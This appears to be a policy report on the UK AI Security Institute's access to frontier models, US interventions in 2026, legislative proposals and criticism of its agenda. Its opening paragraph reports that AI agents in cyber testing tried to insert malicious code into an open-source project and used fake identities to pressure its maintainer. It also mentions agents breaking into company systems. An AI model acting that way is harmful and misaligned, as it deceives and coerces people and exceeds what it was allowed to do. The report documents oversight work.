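The simulation resembled an earlier incident at the Institute. Around the end of July, during routine cyber tests, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the Institute called some of this behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive". A testing body that runs dangerous models without their usual safeguards can itself cause harm. On 1 October the Institute described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work still to do.

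### Washington intervenes

Most of the models the Institute wants to test belong to American companies, and in 2026 the American government took a much closer interest in who could see them. In early June the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. Under the order, companies would give the government a "voluntary" preview of certain models before any other trusted partner, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Ten days later, and three days after Anthropic had launched Fable 5, the administration ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to a member of the House of Lords in the debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

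In August the White House finished its own voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that it came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to the Institute. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the Institute said Anthropic had made clear at the time that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Institute also said it was in daily conversation with the company. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, had reported that Anthropic gave the Institute no explanation. Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic could have told the Institute that everyone abroad was excluded without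 saying why.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the Institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Politico (cited in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior American official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

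The Institute therefore needed more than the companies' willingness. In 2024 it lacked access because companies found testing impractical or preferred to deal with Washington. In September 2026 two companies received a request from their own government that conflicted with their British agreements, which were voluntary and so gave them no legal reason to refuse.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and American developers could again share models with the Institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Narayan confirmed the next day that the Institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced at the end of September for a limited group of users. He credited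 talks at the United Nations and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

When reporters asked whether the access was permanent, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers had never confirmed that the Institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

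### How well voluntary access has worked

| Model | Release | Institute's test before release | Visible effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model | Early 2024 | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | No, according to Politico | None |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | Yes, with the US institute | None |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes, with the US institute | None |
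| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | OpenAI fixed more than a dozen faults |
| Gemini 3 | Late 2025 | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, limited | Yes | None, as Anthropic had already limited access |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes, according to ministers | Not disclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes | None credited to the Institute |
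| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | Probably not, after the White House request | None |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced September 2026, limited | Under way in October | Not disclosed |

The table contains only public cases, so the Institute's full record is probably better. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the science department's annual report, write that the Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, many more than the published cases account for. Companies have little reason to advertise faults they have already fixed. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release on the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes findings based on two years of testing. Computer Weekly quotes Narayan as saying that the Institute worked directly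 with developers to find vulnerabilities "and fix them before they are widely used".

Supporters of the voluntary system can point to the depth of access. OpenAI let the Institute test a model before release with its classifiers off, which is much deeper access than the "early or priority access" of June 2023. In July 2026 the Institute's red team also published lessons from attacking the systems companies use to monitor their internal AI agents for misbehaviour.

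The system has also been quick. The Institute began testing about three months after it was founded, and it published on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the Institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because of early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talent. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the Institute should never become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

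Critics say that access on these terms is less than testers need. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that evaluators who can only question a model, without knowing what data it was trained on, cannot easily tell whether it has unforeseen abilities. Many of the evaluators interviewed for it thought that current methods suited companies better than the public or regulators. The UK government's institute has gained deeper access since then, but in May 2026 its researchers still received no information about how companies train their best models. It also keeps much of its work private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies.

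Part of the companies' reluctance is reasonable. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) examines how outside evaluators access closed models, drawing on workshops with 39 experts from companies, governments and civil society. According to Compare the Cloud's summary, *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*, there are no agreed standards for monitoring or ending evaluators' access, so people who no longer need a model may be able to reach it indefinitely. State-backed hackers could exploit that access. Anthropic raised a similar objection in 2023, when officials asked for model weights. Better rules on how testers connect to a model would make deep access easier to grant, whether or not the law required it.

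Voluntary agreements also cover only the developers who sign them. In July 2026 the Institute compared leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing an American company's model before release therefore gives defenders a few months' warning of what anyone will soon be able to run without safeguards. The warning is valuable, but the fixes a company makes to its own product don't protect people from the open models that follow.

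On this record, the Institute finds serious faults when a developer takes part but has no remedy when one does not. Two of the four cases in which it probably missed a test, both in September 2026, involved companies that already had agreements with the British government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) accepts that voluntary cooperation made the Institute's work possible, but finds that it guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. Developers told the committee that they would not release an unsafe model. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers & Law, so outsiders cannot know what that assurance means in practice.

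### Proposals for a legal duty

Labour had promised compulsory testing before it won power in July 2024. In its reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. It also planned to give the Institute a basis in law. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* notes that this was meant to strengthen the Institute's voluntary work with developers, so the plan did not commit the government to giving the Institute compulsory access.

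No such law followed. On 8 July 2026 Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, and that the Institute already received recent frontier models before deployment. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August that Britain had announced no mandatory testing. The government's 7 September update on AI policy listed no frontier AI bill.

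In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accept outside evaluators embedded in the company. ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator might see a model during its training and early internal use, whereas the Institute's testers usually see it near the end, when the company has already spent the money and planned the launch. But this promise was voluntary, like the one in 2023, and Anthropic made it in the same month that it released Mythos 5.1 without a British test. In a second essay in November, Amodei included testing, auditing and independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

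Narayan said in his October speech that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told IT Pro, in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a new clause on AI for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords.

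Commentators have described this clause differently. Smith's (2026) opinion article for UnHerd, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warned that ministers would gain broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and punish those that did not comply. The clause would reach a developer if, for example, an energy company or data centre used its model and the developer counted as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. By late November, when MPs debated the bill, Miller's *Cyber security* described a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, whose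 company monitors its own agents, wanted the bill to cover near misses too.

If Miller's description is accurate, the clause would apply only after something had gone wrong and would not give the Institute access to any model before release. Smith's version comes closer to a testing duty, but only for developers whose models support essential services. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

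Smith also argued that regulation can cost Britain access to new technology. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU's higher figure suggests that stricter rules may add to delays, though Britain reached 7 per cent without any law on frontier AI.

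A duty in British law would be hard to enforce in the situation of September 2026. The MPs on the business committee acknowledged that companies in the United States and China develop most of the best models, outside the reach of British courts. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company whose own government told it to withhold the model would then have to disobey one government or leave the British market. This is one reason for the committee to want an international convention alongside a national law. It called for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention during its G20 presidency in 2027.

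Burnham adopted a similar aim at the end of November. He wanted other leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit there on 27 and 28 November 2027. One of its four guardrails was that independent experts could check how developers managed their risks. According to 10 Downing Street, the prime minister asked companies to be transparent and to work with the Institute on new standards, and offered its expertise for independent evaluation of their models.

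## Whether a small group of experts narrowed the agenda

The Institute's best-known tests cover biological weapons, cyber attacks and AI agents that exceed their instructions, but not the software that lenders use to judge loan applicants or that police forces use to decide where to patrol. In 2023 critics said that a small, well-connected group had set these priorities, and that some of its members had ties to the companies they were meant to scrutinise. The government's own documents contain a partial answer to this criticism.

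### When experts count as a community

The critics were describing something close to an epistemic community, a term that owes its usual definition to the political scientist Peter Haas. Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. The members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

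- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem, and therefore about which policies would help
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy project that they think will make people better off

Haas argued that governments turn to networks of experts when they face uncertainty, often after a shock, because politicians may not know what is happening or which policy would serve their own interests. These experts explain the causes, rule out some options and suggest others. Their influence lasts longer if they take posts inside government. Haas also pointed out that the members' credentials limit the influence of everyone else in the debate. Experts can therefore narrow an agenda without meaning to, if ministers come to regard only one kind of expertise as relevant.

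Researchers who feared catastrophic harm from AI met much of this definition. They thought preventing a catastrophe was a moral priority, traced the danger to capable systems whose goals developers could not reliably control, and wanted someone to test for dangerous abilities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* lists four activities that hold the group together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Of these, outsiders are most likely to reject forecasting as evidence. In the main risk paper, officials cited surveys in which AI researchers guessed when machines would match people, whereas a trade union lawyer would look for documented cases of unfair dismissal.

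The definition fits loss of control less well, because AI researchers disagreed sharply about that risk. Haas put groups with common interests but disputed knowledge in the same category as interest groups, social movements and bureaucratic coalitions. But he allowed that a like-minded group within a divided profession could qualify, and gave Keynesian economists as an example. On that basis, the researchers who feared loss of control could form an epistemic community even though AI researchers as a whole could not.

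Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would keep lobbying. Nobody could apply this test in 2023 because the disputed claims were about AI systems that did not yet exist.

Most studies of epistemic communities have looked only at scientists, according to *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013). Looking only at scientists could mislead anyone studying the Taskforce, because three of the seven members of its advisory board worked in national security, a profession with its own shared beliefs and a strong claim to special knowledge. There may have been two communities around the Taskforce, one mainly worried about losing control of AI and the other about its misuse.

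### Overlapping roles

A few people appear repeatedly in the government's documents.

| Person | Role in the Taskforce | Role in the main risk paper | Role at the summit and afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Review panel | Chaired the State of the Science report |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Review panel | Joined the American institute in 2024 as head of AI safety |
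| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | None published | Negotiated with countries and companies for Sunak |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | None published | Oversaw the demonstrations, then chaired the Institute |

Christiano's roles overlapped most closely. He had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, which included ARC Evals, one of the Taskforce's first partners. He advised the Taskforce while it was working with his centre, and he commented on the main paper, in which officials used ARC Evals' tests of AI agents as evidence.

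Many more people worked with Bengio on the State of the Science report. About 100 experts worked on the 2025 edition, according to Opinio Juris, and the science department provided operational support. The number of contributors made it hard for any one group to control the text, though Bengio, as chair, still had more say than anyone else.

The Taskforce's staff came from a similar circle. In the first progress report, the UK Government named five places where the Taskforce's new researchers had worked. Two were technology companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and the other three, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, specialise in the safety of advanced AI. Hogarth had set out to hire people who had worked on frontier models, a requirement that few specialists in employment law or policing would have met.

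GCHQ's director sat on the Taskforce's board, and its officials contributed to Annex A. Critics paid much less attention to the security services than to the AI researchers, although misuse took up half of the summit's agenda.

These overlaps are all documented. They show that the same people had several chances to influence the government, but not what advice anyone gave or whether officials took it.

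### The objection in its holders' words

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter. Connected by Data, which campaigns to give communities more say over data and AI, organised it with the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the Open Rights Group, which defends digital rights. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced the letter for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Amnesty International, Liberty, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed it, as did trade union confederations that represent tens of millions of workers worldwide.

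The signatories quoted the government's own claim that AI would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another", and complained that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They called it "a closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about remote dangers from frontier AI, and pointed out that the corporations building these systems were also trying to shape the rules.

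They wrote that for millions of people the harms were already "felt in the here and now". Their examples included workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, biometric surveillance, predictive policing, and artists and small businesses losing out to a handful of large companies. They argued that solving these problems would also "lay the foundations" for managing future risks. GO-Science had made a similar argument in Annex A.

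Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale". Ministers had no good answer to this, because they could change how their own departments used AI without waiting for China or the United States to agree.

The letter's signatories blamed the companies and a selective guest list, not a network of safety researchers. Some academics also focused on the companies. Peta Masters, in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), worried that frontier developers had an interest in mystifying outsiders. Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024) reported that many people thought Sunak's long public interview with Elon Musk showed that the industry had too much influence. Helen Margetts, an Oxford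 political scientist, was uncomfortable that Sunak had questioned Musk rather than the other way round.

Other critics did target the researchers and their funders. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies the effects of automated decisions, accepts in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks deserve attention. But it argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Longtermism gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good, and many of its members treat an AI catastrophe as one of the most important problems. In a separate commentary on the summit, AlgorithmWatch suggested that the press had helped groups that warn of catastrophe, because journalists find the subject appealing.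 Most reporting on the summit had repeated the emphasis on frontier risks, and even critical articles tended to treat the technology as unstoppable instead of asking what was missing from the discussion.

Jess Whittlestone, the head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, worked on extreme risks herself, but she told TIME in 2023 that she was "almost worrying" that the focus on them had "gone too far". She thought that British policymakers were neglecting inequality, disinformation, the concentration of power and AI's effects on democracy, and she had encouraged officials to bring AI ethics experts into the summit. She saw no need to choose between addressing present and future harms, because many of the same remedies, such as oversight and more scrutiny of technology companies, would help with both. Her field would have benefited from more attention to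 extreme risks, so she had no obvious reason to overstate her criticism.

### Money and conflicts of interest

Reporters traced the ties between the Taskforce, AI companies and effective altruism in the weeks before the summit. The most detailed account here is Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit.

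The reporters found that Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, had raised £130 million in 2022 from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders. By the time of the summit, Hassabis ran Google DeepMind and Suleyman ran Inflection. Clifford, on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, was therefore negotiating for the government with two companies whose heads had invested in his own.

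Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million while Christiano was both working at OpenAI and advising the funder. At the time he was living with the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who by 2023 was advising Christiano's centre. David Krueger, who helped plan the Taskforce's research, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist organisations, though the reporters did not say how much of this was research funding.

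The investigation was openly hostile. The reporters wrote that effective altruism "centres on" taking well-paid work to give money away, which is only one of the movement's ideas. They also did not identify any government decision that these ties had changed. A funder that worries about AI catastrophe will naturally pay researchers who share its concern, so a grant may be more a sign of a researcher's existing beliefs than a cause of them.

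The ties also gave people different interests. An investor in an AI company might want light rules, but a group that evaluates models gains work and standing when governments decide that models need evaluation. The Taskforce's partners, including ARC Evals, had this second interest. Critics who focused on the companies paid less attention to it.

The government dealt most fully with Hogarth's conflicts of interest. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he had held shares in Anthropic, Lakera, Conjecture and Stability AI, all of which were within the Taskforce's scope. He sold his shares in the first three and in Faculty, which was outside the Taskforce's scope. Officials had the sale prices calculated as of June 2023, when he became chair, so that he could not profit from anything that happened to the companies while he was in office. He kept his stake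 in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it.

Hogarth also kept working as a partner at Plural, his venture fund. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies within the Institute's scope, to stay out of government purchases from companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on private information. These rules addressed financial conflicts but could not address critics' other worry, that he already believed advanced AI was dangerous and had said so publicly before ministers chose him. Ministers might reasonably have considered that a qualification for the job.

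Much less is known about the rest of the board. In September 2023 the government said all appointments would follow the science department's normal policy on conflicts of interest. The Citizens asked the department what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but received no answer.

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned in its report on large language models that even the appearance of conflicts of interest could damage confidence in the government's work on AI. The committee praised people who gave up income to enter public service, but it wanted ministers to publish more about how they managed such conflicts and to confirm within six months of an appointment that the arrangements were complete. It also asked for safeguards against regulatory capture and groupthink, including outside challenge to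 officials' policy work.

The peers agreed with the open letter that the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, but they proposed a different remedy. They wanted more attention to AI's economic opportunities as well as to near-term security and societal risks. In the House of Commons, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee worried that May about whether the Institute could get access to enough models, which is not a complaint that it was doing too much frontier testing.

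Two of the main figures in this history, Sunak and Clifford, later went to work with Anthropic. In September 2025 ACOBA, the committee that reviewed former ministers' new jobs, addressed Sunak's application to become a paid senior adviser to the company in its *Advice Letter* (2025). A year later Clifford took a post managing Anthropic's international affairs while still chairing ARIA, the government's research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*.

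A UK Parliament letter asked the government what assessment it had made before allowing Clifford to hold both posts, and whether any conflict could be too serious to manage through recusal. Clifford announced on 7 September 2026 that he would leave ARIA so that his new job would not become a distraction. He agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor.

These appointments show how easily people moved between the government and a company it was testing. But they are weak evidence of why either man supported a policy in 2023, since neither joined Anthropic until two or three years later.

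### The reply

The government did ask sceptics to comment on the main risk paper. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, had publicly criticised the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training large models. He and a colleague argued that its signatories, including Bengio and Hogarth, were dwelling on speculative dangers and neglecting real ones. Another reviewer, William Isaac, had co-written a well-known 2016 study of how predictive policing can reproduce bias in police records, one of the harms that the civil society groups accused the summit of ignoring.

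The UK Government also gave present harms a substantial place in the paper. It put societal harms before misuse and loss of control, and gave them about as much space as loss of control. It named recruitment, lending and healthcare as areas where biased decisions could have "profound consequences". Officials even began their argument about losing control with systems already in use, such as medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed American patients and recommendation algorithms that led people to extremist content. They wrote that organisations kept using such systems because the systems were cheaper than people or worked at least as well. This links present and future harms much as Whittlestone recommended.

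The paper also includes the critics' objection that worrying about loss of control distracts from present harms. A group that only wanted to alarm ministers would probably have left this objection out.

Other parts of the summit also covered more than catastrophic risk. Societal harm was one of the four subjects the Taskforce demonstrated to delegates. In the Declaration, countries listed human rights, fairness, bias and privacy among the issues governments needed to address. They also dropped the most alarming sentence about AI systems seeking influence, so even if a network of safety researchers had supplied it, other governments did not have to accept it.

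Some observers defended the limited agenda. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023), Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, urged critics not to "let the perfect be the enemy of the good", because the alternative was not a better event. CSIS agreed that the summit had emphasised long-term risks and caused controversy, but credited the government with defining its scope precisely and judged the result a substantive contribution to global governance.

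### Where the reply falls short

The reviewers could comment on the paper but not choose its subject. Officials had limited it to frontier AI, which excluded most of the systems in the open letter. A program that scores loan applicants or predicts where crimes will happen usually does one job with one kind of data. It may harm thousands of people without coming close to "today's most advanced models". Officials could therefore discuss bias at length and still leave out predictive policing and facial recognition, as they did in the main paper.

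Haas quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that the definition of the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". The decision to hold a summit on frontier AI determined which harms would be central before anyone wrote the risk papers. Even the most sceptical reviewer could only adjust the balance within the subject of frontier AI.

The Institute's staffing is a second test of whether the agenda narrowed. Rumman Chowdhury, the specialist in AI's social harms whom Hogarth had announced in October 2023, had left her post as a research director by the following February. In his third report, Hogarth said this was partly to let her concentrate on her other projects. Like a company's announcement, his explanation may leave out a good deal, but it does not show that anyone pushed her out. Krueger, who worried about humans losing control of AI, left at the same time.

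Hogarth replaced Chowdhury with another research director, Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who had begun collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Summerfield's societal impacts team would study how interacting with advanced AI affects people, and which tasks they use it for at home and at work. This research is useful, but it concerns people who use AI themselves. An algorithm can also harm people who never use it, such as workers it dismisses or loan applicants it rejects.

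Bias became a still lower priority in February 2025, when the government renamed the Institute and said it would not focus on the subject. This directly confirmed the civil society groups' fears, although by then Labour was in office and different people were making the decisions.

The same change weakens the case for blaming researchers worried about loss of control, because loss of control was also missing from the department's examples of the Institute's priorities. If one group of experts gained from the new emphasis, it was the security professionals. Annex B had set out much of their agenda in 2023. Their influence is just as hard to prove, since a government that wanted to sound practical about AI might have chosen security without their advice.

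### Who chose the scope

Haas proposed a demanding method for showing that experts had changed a policy. Researchers should identify the experts and their beliefs, trace what they did, show that they influenced decision makers at particular moments, and consider other explanations for the outcome. Researchers should also compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and the periods before and after the experts arrived.

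The timing in Britain fits the critics' account. Nitarshan Rajkumar joined the science department in April 2023, and by June ministers had moved from promoting AI to worrying about its dangers. But in May Sunak also met the heads of three AI companies, who were all warning about extreme risks by then. The dates don't show how much of the change was due to the researchers and how much to the companies, and several of the people involved had belonged to both groups.

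Officials also had reasons for a narrow agenda. In September they explained that other international bodies were already working on misinformation, bias and automation. A limited subject was easier to negotiate in ten weeks, and it let Britain lead on something that neither the G7 nor the European Union had claimed. Haas recognised that leaders sometimes call in experts to justify a policy they already want, but added that the experts may still move it further than the leaders intended. Both could have happened here. Nobody has published officials' and board members' advice on the summit's scope from June to September, so any claim about who settled it rests on circumstantial evidence.

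The Paris summit of February 2025 provides a rough comparison. Bengio's international report, published shortly beforehand, gave delegates a longer and more authoritative account of AI's dangers than those at Bletchley had received. The French hosts still chose a much broader agenda, which included jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. This suggests that the host government had more control over the agenda than the experts who advised it, though Paris is only one case and political opinion had also changed by then.
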